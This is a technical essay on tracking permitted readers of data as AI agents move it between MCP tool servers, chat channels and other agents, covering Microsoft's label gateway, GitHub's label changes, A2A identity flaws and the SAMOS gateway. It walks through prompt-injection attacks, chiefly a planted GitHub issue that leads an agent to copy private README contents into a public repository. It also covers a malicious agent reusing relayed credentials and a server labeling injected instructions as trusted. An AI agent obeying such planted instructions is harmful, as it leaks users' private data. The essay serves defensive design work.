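Alice could also lose access herself. If she leaves finance at 9:10, late resolution still lets her agent send Chen Li the summary, because it checks only the audience. Researchers disagree about similar cases. Zegarelli, Vazou and Guarnieri contrast two examples. In one, a patient lets a hospital receive data and then withdraws that permission, and the hospital may not pass the data on to a doctor. In the other, a program sends input to a component for cleaning, closes that route and then opens one from the component to a database. The order of events is the same, but the cleaned input may be stored there. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (Broberg, van Delft and Sands, 2015) concludes that such choices typically have no single best answer, so designers should make them deliberately.

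Some tools read and send data in a single call. Kravchenko and colleagues tested one that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. If the host waits for the ledger's label before checking the recipient, the email has already been sent, so APPA uses a label that the deployer declared for the tool in advance.

### Channels with a readable history

In a chat channel, people can read a message long after the agent posts it. Suppose Alice and Chen Li are the only members of a private channel when the agent posts the budget summary. In March somebody adds Chen Wu, the guest from another company, who scrolls back and reads the summary. The host's check was correct about the members at the time, but the chat service controls access to the history, and the host's check doesn't run again.

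Strictly, a channel's audience includes everyone who might ever join. If any member can invite guests, that could be anybody, and the host could never post confidential data there. A host that counts just the current members guarantees only that nobody without permission can read the message when it is posted, and people who join later might still read it.

Group names help if an administrator ties the channel's membership to the finance group, so that the chat service adds and removes people as the group changes. Anyone who joins the channel later and reads its history will then be in finance. With late resolution, the host can see that the data's permitted readers and the channel's audience are both "finance", and allow the post. With early resolution, the check fails because the host has to compare a fixed list of readers with an audience that can grow.

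The agent could also put the summary in a document that only finance may open, and post a link to it. Drive would check each reader's access when they open the link. Readers would need an extra click, but people who leave finance could no longer open the document.

### Links, domains and mailing lists

That suggestion works only if the address alone doesn't open the document. When a Drive file is open to "anyone with the link", the address works like a password. The owner may have sent the link to five people and intended nobody else to have it. Treating the file as public would give the host far too large a reader set. By contrast, Google's (2019) slides about Zanzibar show a truly public item, a video whose viewers are "All Users".

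When the agent reads from a link-shared file, the host should therefore add no readers because of the link, but it should assume that everybody can see whatever the agent writes to the file.

The address needs the same reader set as the file. If the agent posts the address in a channel, everyone there can open the file, even though the agent hasn't copied any of its contents. A tool that returns addresses as harmless metadata would hide this leak from the host.

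When a file is open to a whole domain, the host has to check each address in the company's directory to confirm that it belongs to an employee, and expand it if it belongs to a list. Checking only that the address ends in @example.com would wrongly reject Chen Li's Slack account, which has a home address. It could also leak data. If project@example.com is a mailing list that includes Dana, the outside auditor, the host would send Dana a file that only employees may read.

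The host can't always expand a mailing list. A member may be an address at another company that forwards mail to fifty people, and the list's server may have no record of them. Zanzibar can follow nested groups because it stores them all, but no single system stores every mailing list. The host should treat an unexpanded list as an unknown audience and ask the user before sending anything confidential.

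Replies are easier. If an email went to project@example.com and the agent replies to the same list, the host can match the two names without expanding either. Under late resolution, the match is correct even if the membership has changed, as long as the list's current members may read its earlier mail. The match doesn't help if the reply also quotes the finance file.

### Bots and service accounts

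A group stands for its members, but a bot stands for everyone who can read what its program stores or repeats. Suppose the Reports bot in the finance channel saves each message in a database that two contractors manage, and posts a weekly digest for all staff. The audience of a post in that channel then includes the contractors and all staff. If another bot copies the digest to a customer website, the audience also includes the customers.

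In the finance-file example, the host blocked a post partly because the Reports bot had no access to the file. An administrator might respond by adding the bot to the finance group. Once Chen Wu had left the channel, every account in it would be in the reader set, so the check would pass and the digest would send the summary to all staff. To prevent this, the host has to replace the bot in the audience with whoever receives its output, and do the same for any bots among those recipients.

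It shouldn't do the same on the reader side, where a service account should count only as itself. A company may let a backup program's service account read every file without letting the program's administrators read the budget. Permission to copy files for backup also doesn't determine what the program may do with a chat message, so even an exact match between reader and recipient is weak evidence if the recipient is a program.

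No directory lists the people who can read what a bot receives. The bot's operator would have to declare them, and the host would have to trust that declaration or assume that anyone might see what it sends to the bot. A bot that only adds a thumbs-up to messages and stores nothing could have a very short list of readers.

AI assistants are harder to describe this way, because they can keep text in memory and repeat it in other words weeks later. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that if an agent's memory has no labels, the system can't tell one user's preferences from a group's confidential instructions, and data leaks between sessions by default. Labeling everything the agent stores and retrieves would address this, as long as one organization controls the memory. APPA does something similar for temporary helper agents by starting each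 one with its parent's label, so a parent can't remove restrictions by handing data to a new helper.

### When one agent calls another

Labels are harder to keep when the other agent belongs to someone else. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs, lets agents from different companies assign tasks to one another. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* handles identity in the connection between two agents rather than in their messages. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analyzed version 1.0.0 and found that each agent still learns only its immediate caller's identity.

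Suppose Alice's agent asks a reporting agent for the budget, and the reporting agent asks a third agent that guards the finance files. The third agent can see that the reporting agent called, but the protocol doesn't identify Alice as the person who made the request. If the third agent treats the reporting agent as an ordinary reader, it refuses. If the company has given the reporting agent broad access so that it can serve everyone, the third agent releases the budget whether Alice or Chen Wu asked for it.

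Lotfi and colleagues describe a related attack on credentials. The last agent in a chain can pause and ask for authorization, and the request travels back to the user without a record of which agent made it. The user may then supply a credential that a malicious agent in the middle keeps and reuses. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) adds that, by design, the protocol does not specify what such a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

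They also found that A2A assigns no owner to a shared conversation history. Any authenticated client that knows the history's ID can start a task in it and receive an answer based on another client's data. The ID therefore works much like a sharing link, so a host can't list who may read what it sends to such an agent. Their list of flaws also includes data leaking through an open stream of updates after someone's access has ended.

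These are gaps in the specification, and a particular product may add its own protections. Lotfi and colleagues used language models to turn the specification into a formal model and search it for flaws. Experts confirmed eleven of the candidate flaws (73.3%). Separate machine-checked models reproduced the problems with caller identity and shared histories, and the proposed fixes removed those problems in the models. Lotfi and colleagues didn't test the attacks on deployed agents.

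To identify the caller, they propose a signed token that names the original requester and every agent in the chain. A draft at the IETF, which sets internet standards, also proposes tokens that carry the user's identity along A2A calls. With such a token, the agent guarding the budget could check whether Alice may read it, if it could match the name in the token to a name on the file. It would still have to count the reporting agent in the audience, because the answer passes through that agent on its way to Alice.

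*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists identity standards for agents among the gaps that standards bodies still need to fill. A company that runs all three agents could use its own software to pass Alice's identity and the reader set along with each request. If an outside company ran the reporting agent, Alice's agent would do better to call the finance agent directly.

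## Carrying reader labels between tool servers and agents

A company that runs all its own agents can pass reader sets between them however it likes, but most agents get data from MCP servers that other organizations wrote. Those agents and servers need an agreed place in each message for labels. MCP already provides one, a field called `_meta` that tool descriptions, calls and results can each include for extra information. Programs can ignore any entry there that they don't recognize.

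### Labels inside an MCP message

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a design that uses this field to bring FIDES's labels to ordinary MCP tools. Servers label the results they return, and the client labels the calls it makes.

Each label has an address in JSONPath, a standard notation for pointing to one part of a structured message. The address `$` means the whole message, and `$.arguments.content` means the text that a tool is about to send. In Microsoft's example, an agent is about to announce in a Teams channel that a new model will come out on Friday. The call has two labels:

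| Part of the call | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `$` | untrusted | everyone |
| `$.arguments.content` | trusted | two people, listed by ID |

The first label covers the conversation that produced the call. Untrusted text has reached the model, so an attacker may have influenced the decision to post or the choice of channel. The second label covers the announcement, which the agent could have kept in a variable, as FIDES does.

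Parts without a label inherit one from whatever contains them, so the channel's ID counts as untrusted and public here. Labels also pass upward to unlabeled containers, so a server that labels every email in a list doesn't have to label the list too. Servers that support labels can work out a result's labels from those on the call. For example, a translation tool could give the translated text the same readers as the original.

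### A gateway for servers without labels

Most servers don't supply labels. Microsoft has therefore published the code of a gateway, a program that sits between the client and the servers and adds labels to results on their way back. It covers selected tools in Work IQ, a set of Microsoft servers that connect agents to company mail and Teams. To add another server, a developer has to provide three things for each tool:

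1. a description of how the tool structures its results
2. a Python function that works out the labels on a result
3. a policy that decides whether a call may run, unless a built-in policy fits.

The Python function would produce the reader set. For a mail tool, it might collect the addresses on each email. Its author then has to handle blind copies, mailing lists and everything else that makes those addresses an imperfect list of readers.

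Microsoft also suggests a quicker method based on MCP's tool annotations, which are yes-or-no hints about what a tool does. These include whether it only reads data, whether it deals with outside systems, and whether it can destroy something. A client could always allow a read-only tool that stays within a closed system. If a read-only tool reaches outside, the client could allow it only when every argument is public, since a search query can carry data out. It could ask the user before any destructive call. It could also label results from outside systems as untrusted and results that require a login as private.

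This method would take very little work per server, and MCP's defaults are cautious, since a client should assume that an unannotated tool is destructive and interacts with external systems. But the method can't produce a reader set. If a tool requires Ana to log in, the client can infer that its results aren't public, but not whether Ben may read them.

### The policy for a Teams channel

In Microsoft's design, a server can publish a policy with each tool, again in `_meta`. The prototype uses Rego, a language for writing access rules. Evaluating a policy produces one of three decisions: allow the call, deny it or ask the user. During evaluation, the program can call read-only tools to fetch facts it needs, such as a channel's membership.

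Microsoft's sample policy for posting in a Teams channel amounts to these steps:

1. If the label on `$` is trusted, allow the call.
2. Otherwise, fetch the channel's members and collect their user IDs. This is the audience A.
3. Take the list of readers from the message's label. This is R.
4. Compute A \ R. If nobody remains, allow the call.
5. If anybody remains, ask the user to approve, and list the remaining IDs.

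Suppose Ana, Ben and Dev have the directory IDs 3d37, a7f6 and c105 (real ones are much longer). The policy then gives these results:

| Label on `$` | Readers of the message | Channel members | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrusted | 3d37, a7f6 | 3d37, a7f6 | Allow |
| untrusted | 3d37, a7f6 | 3d37, a7f6, c105 | Ask about c105 |
| trusted | 3d37, a7f6 | 3d37, a7f6, c105 | Allow |

In the last row, Dev gets a message he isn't allowed to read, and nobody asks Ana first. This follows from the either-or rule in the FIDES experiments, which treats a release as intentional if no untrusted text could have caused it.

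The rule can expose private code when the same agent also uses GitHub. GitHub labels files from private repositories as trusted because only collaborators can change them. An agent that has read only private source code is therefore in a trusted context, and the Teams policy lets it post that code in any channel, whoever is in it. Even without an attacker, the model might misread the request or pick the wrong channel, and a reader check could catch the mistake. A company worried about this could remove the first step and accept more prompts.

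The sample also handles incomplete answers badly. Rego builds the audience by collecting each member's `userId`, and it silently skips any member whose entry lacks that field. If the response contains no member list, the audience is empty. Nobody remains after the subtraction, so the sample allows the call as if every member were permitted to read the message. Developers who copy the sample should make step 4 also require the number of IDs to equal the number of members returned, so that both cases go to the user.

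### When the label uses other names

The readers in Microsoft's example are object IDs from the company's directory. These IDs match those of channel members as long as the data came from Teams or another service that uses the same directory.

Now suppose the message summarizes an email, and its label lists ana@firm.example and ben@firm.example. The context is untrusted, and the channel contains only Ana and Ben. The subtraction removes nobody, because no address equals an object ID. A prompt warns Ana that the message would be released to users 3d37 (Ben) and a7f6 (Ana herself).

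If Dev is in the channel as well, the prompt lists three IDs. He is the only one of the three who wasn't allowed to read the email, but Ana can't tell that from the prompt. Nothing leaks unless she approves, but she probably will after a few false alarms.

The gateway's labeling function is a better place to translate names than the policy, because it runs before the client combines anything. It could look up each address in the company's directory, replace it with an object ID and drop any address it can't find. A policy that compares the members' email addresses with the label works for a message based only on emails. But if the agent has combined an email with a Teams message, the intersection of their reader lists is already empty by the time the policy checks it.

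The reader list also doesn't provide for a namespace. By convention, Model Context Protocol metadata keys start with a domain name, as in Microsoft's `com.github.ifc/labels`, which keeps two organizations from using the same key for different things. The readers in Microsoft's example have no such prefix. Object IDs are long enough that an accidental clash is very unlikely, but short logins can clash. If two code hosts each use `ben` for a different person, a string comparison falsely merges them. A prefix such as `github.com/ben` would prevent this.

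### A prompt that people can use

Microsoft's prompt lists the right set of accounts, A \ R, which is better than asking "Allow this message?" But it lists them by object ID, which is of little use to Ana. A host could instead show each account's name and employer, preferably taken from the company's directory, since guests can choose their own display names.

It would also help to separate people who may not read the data from accounts that the host couldn't identify. For the finance summary, a prompt could look like this:

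- Chen Wu, a guest from partner.example, may not read the finance file.
- The host couldn't identify the account that uses chenli@home.example.
- The Reports bot may pass the message on to others.

Alice may want to remove Chen Wu from the channel, ask Chen Li about the home address and find out where the bot sends its digest. Given a single list of three IDs, she could only send the summary or give up.

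Even a well-written prompt can go out of date, because somebody else may join the channel while Alice is deciding. After she approves, the host should fetch the channel's members again and treat her approval as covering only the accounts listed in the prompt.

Such prompts are still rare. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol blog reported that no MCP client showed tool annotations in its approval prompts. Microsoft has since worked with GitHub on an experimental feature in Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. The feature keeps a label for the conversation, updates it after every tool result and shows a dialog when a call breaks a policy. The built-in policies cover only some of the tools in GitHub's own server, so this version wouldn't check a message from mail to Teams.

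### GitHub's label changes in May 2026

GitHub's MCP server is one of the few that supply labels themselves. Its developers tried reader lists but gave them up after about a week.

pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) documents version 1.0.4, dated May 11. Confidentiality in that version was a list. The only value with a defined name was "public", but the list could also hold the names of individual readers. For private repositories, GitHub first used the repository's owner as a placeholder. This was a poor substitute for the real readers, since the owner of a company's repository is usually the account of the organization, which never matches a person. GitHub then replaced the owner with the logins of the repository's collaborators.

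Searches needed a further rule because one search can return issues from several repositories. GitHub described the first attempt in a code change that its developers merged on May 13. If any repository in the results was public, the whole result was public. If all were private, only people who were collaborators on every repository could read the result.

The second half of that rule is right, but the first half could leak data. Suppose Alice's agent searches for issues about invoices and finds some in a public documentation repository and others in a private payroll repository, which only Alice and Bo may read. Under the first rule the combined result is public, so the agent may copy payroll issues into a comment that anyone can see. The correct reader set comes from intersection:

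everyone ∩ {Alice, Bo} = {Alice, Bo}.

GitHub corrected the rule accordingly. The mistake is easy to make because the original description called the rule a "least upper bound", which is the right operation if labels with fewer readers count as higher, as they do in FIDES. If "public" counts as the highest label, the least upper bound of public and private is public, which is what the first rule produced. The documentation for the next version ranks public highest and correctly calls for the greatest lower bound.

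The developers also removed a fallback that put the owner back into the reader set, because it could make the set too large. Suppose a search covers one private repository that Bo owns and another that he can't open. If the program found no one who could read both and added Bo, he could receive issues from the second repository. Leaving the set empty would have blocked some messages but leaked nothing.

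Version 1.0.5 followed on May 18. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), it replaced the list with a single word, "public" or "private", and it labels a result private if any of it comes from a private repository. The client has to ask GitHub who the actual readers are when data is about to leave.

The package's documentation doesn't explain why GitHub dropped the lists. The new design has the usual advantages of late resolution, and the server no longer has to fetch the collaborators every time an agent opens a file. The lookup still fails for users with read-only access.

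| Stage | Readers of a private repository | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | The owner | Often an organization |
| Collaborator lists | Each collaborator's login | Needs a lookup on every read |
| Version 1.0.5 | The word "private" | The client has to find the readers |

GitHub still gives each set of search results one label, whereas Microsoft's format allows a label for every item. A later version of the documentation on pkg.go.dev justifies GitHub's choice on the grounds that the whole set enters the agent's context together, and the agent can then copy any part of it anywhere. Labels on single items might encourage a developer to release a "public" item that had arrived alongside private data. This reasoning suits a client like Copilot CLI, which keeps one label for the entire conversation, but a client that stores each item in its own variable could safely use a label for each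 item.

### What the word "private" leaves out

Suppose a company has two private repositories, `payroll` and `website`. Alice and Bo can read both, but Farah, a contractor, can read only `website`. Alice asks her agent to fix a bug in the website. The agent finds a related issue in `payroll` and quotes it in a comment on `website`.

With only public and private labels, the data is private and so is the destination, so the check passes. Farah can then read the payroll issue. Reader lists would have caught this, because

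{Alice, Bo, Farah} \ {Alice, Bo} = {Farah}.

Microsoft says its coding assistant can finish a task without interruption if it works only on public repositories or only on private ones, which allows this kind of transfer. The labels stop the agent from moving private data into a public repository, which is the worse leak because anybody might see it. But they don't keep one private project separate from another, and in a company with hundreds of private repositories that may be what the owners want most.

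GitHub's late lookup could identify the permitted readers, but only if the client still has a record of which repository the data came from, which the label "private" doesn't include. For a single file, the client can take the repository's name from the call. For a search, it has to check which repositories in the results are private and keep a list of them for the rest of the conversation. After an agent has read from five private repositories, the permitted readers are the people who can open all five, but the combined label is still just "private".

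A label such as "readers of firm/payroll", in the style of Zanzibar's `doc:budget#viewer`, would solve this. It is nearly as short as the marker and doesn't reveal any logins.

The lookup also depends on the tool, because GitHub uses "private" for several different groups of readers. It covers team member lists, which only people in the organization may see, and a user's own profile, which includes a count of private repositories that only that user can see. A client that always looked up repository collaborators would sometimes get the wrong people or find no repository to look up.

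The marker works poorly with the Teams policy too. In standard Rego, "private" isn't a list, so the set of permitted readers is empty and the prompt lists every member of the channel. The same happens with "public" unless the function that reads labels converts it first. Without that conversion, an agent that had read an untrusted public web page would have to ask before posting a public document.

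### Whether a client can rely on a server's labels

Microsoft's labels work only with software adapted to them, because a client doesn't look for metadata keys its developers don't know about. Wider use would need a change to MCP itself, and Microsoft plans to develop a proposal for one with the MCP community.

An earlier proposal, SEP-1913, addresses some of the same problems. An SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, proposes a major change to MCP. Developers at GitHub and OpenAI wrote SEP-1913 after finding gaps in MCP while using it in their products. It would let servers mark returned data as private or as having low, medium or high sensitivity. Within a session, the sensitivity could rise but never fall, and a record of where the data came from would grow as the agent combined sources.

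None of these marks lists readers. Under SEP-1913, a host could keep highly sensitive data away from tools that reach outside systems, but it couldn't use the sensitivity level to determine whether Ben may see a particular email. The record of sources might help if it identified each source precisely enough for the host to look up who may read that source.

SEP-1913 hasn't become part of the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* listed 32 final and 4 accepted proposals in May 2026, and SEP-1913 wasn't among them. In July, Model Context Protocol still listed it as a draft, meaning it has a sponsor and is going through informal review. The protocol's core maintainers would formally review it next.

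Any scheme like this has to deal with dishonest servers. When developers discussed the first tool annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, questioned how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's title. As a compromise, the specification defines all annotations as hints. Clients must distrust them by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them based on what its developers or users know about the server.

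The compromise makes sense for hints that mainly save people time. If a company runs its own mail server, its clients can skip a confirmation when the server marks a tool as read-only, but they should still ask for one when using a server someone found on the internet. The Model Context Protocol blog also suggests that if a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, the protocol should treat it as a contract and enforce it somewhere else, such as in the authorization system. Reader sets fall into that category because a host that relies on a false one can send data to the wrong person.

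How much a false label matters depends on what it describes:

| False information from a server | Whose data it can expose |
|---|---|
| Everyone may read this document of mine | People whose data the server already has |
| This text is trusted | Anyone whose data the agent has |
| This channel has only two members | Anyone whose data the agent posts there |
| My posting tool may always run | Anyone whose data the agent sends to the tool |

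The first row is the least worrying. A dishonest mail server could leak the mail it stores without an agent, so a false reader set gives it little extra power. The second row is much worse because the Teams policy lets the agent post anything, regardless of readers, when its context is trusted. A malicious server could disable the check for everybody's data by labeling its own injected instructions as trusted.

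The last row follows from letting servers publish the policies for their own tools. Either a client should accept a policy only from a server it would trust with the data, or an administrator should write the policy in the gateway.

A label can also become too loose when data passes through a server. Suppose Ana's agent sends a confidential email to a translation tool, and the server marks the translation as public. If the client accepts that label, the agent can post the translation anywhere. The client can prevent this by joining the label on the result with the labels on everything it sent, as FIDES does. The joined label would sometimes be stricter than necessary, but an incorrect label from the server could then only add restrictions.

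### SAMOS

The company that deploys an agent can supply its own labels instead of relying on untrusted ones. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University (Ntousakis, 2026), presents SAMOS, a gateway that allows this. SAMOS labels tools instead of data. Each tool gets a high or low mark for the data it reads and another for the places it writes to. A tool that reads private repositories has a high read mark, and one that writes only to public repositories has a low write mark. Optional annotations limit which network addresses, files and programs a tool may use.

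The tool's developer can provide the marks, but whoever deploys the server can add to or change them. Every call goes through the gateway, which keeps a confidentiality level for the session and compares it with the marks on the next tool.

The case study is an attack on GitHub's MCP server that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner discovered. As Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, describes it, the attacker files an issue in a public repository, and the text of the issue tells the agent to publish information about the repository's author. Without a gateway, the attack goes like this:

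1. The user asks the agent to deal with the open issues in the public repository.
2. The agent reads the attacker's issue.
3. Following the instructions in it, the agent lists all the user's repositories and opens the README file in each, including a private one.
4. The agent writes what it found into the public repository's README, where the attacker can read it.

SAMOS stops the attack at step 3. Reading the public issue gives the session a low level, so the gateway blocks its attempt to read a private repository.

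SAMOS is unusual in blocking the read. Under Denning's rules, an agent that has read public data may then read private data, and only a later write to a public place breaks the rules. SAMOS also stops an agent from reading a public bug report and then looking for the cause in private code at a developer's request, even if the agent would never publish any of that code. Microsoft's design lets the agent read the code and intervenes when it tries to post in public. In SAMOS, "low" seems to mean both that data is public and that an attacker may have written it. Separate labels for confidentiality and integrity, as in FIDES, avoid this confusion.

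Labeling whole tools causes a second problem, because the same GitHub tool opens files in both public and private repositories. Ntousakis considers two solutions. The tool could report the confidentiality of each file it returns, which is roughly what GitHub's labels now do. The gateway would get this report only after the tool had read the file, but it could still withhold the file from the agent. The developer could instead split the tool into one for public files and one for private files. The gateway could then check a call before it ran, but the agent would have to choose the right tool.

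Ntousakis supports the design with this one case study and doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks it would block. He assumes that the tools behave honestly, and acknowledges that people have to write the marks by hand and that two levels may be too few. SAMOS doesn't record who the readers are, so it never has to match an email address with a chat ID, but it also can't keep the payroll issue from Farah.

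Ntousakis designed the SAMOS gateway to start a new session whenever a client connects and to store the confidentiality level with that session. MCP has since removed sessions from the protocol, in its July 2026 version (GitHub, 2026). A gateway that uses this version needs another way to tell which calls belong to the same conversation, such as an identifier that the host adds to each call. SEP-1913's rule that sensitivity can't fall within a session would need the same kind of identifier.

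Microsoft's format suits the new version better because the client sends the conversation's current label with every call, so the gateway doesn't have to store it. But the gateway then depends on the client to report that label correctly, whereas SAMOS computes the label from the calls that pass through it.
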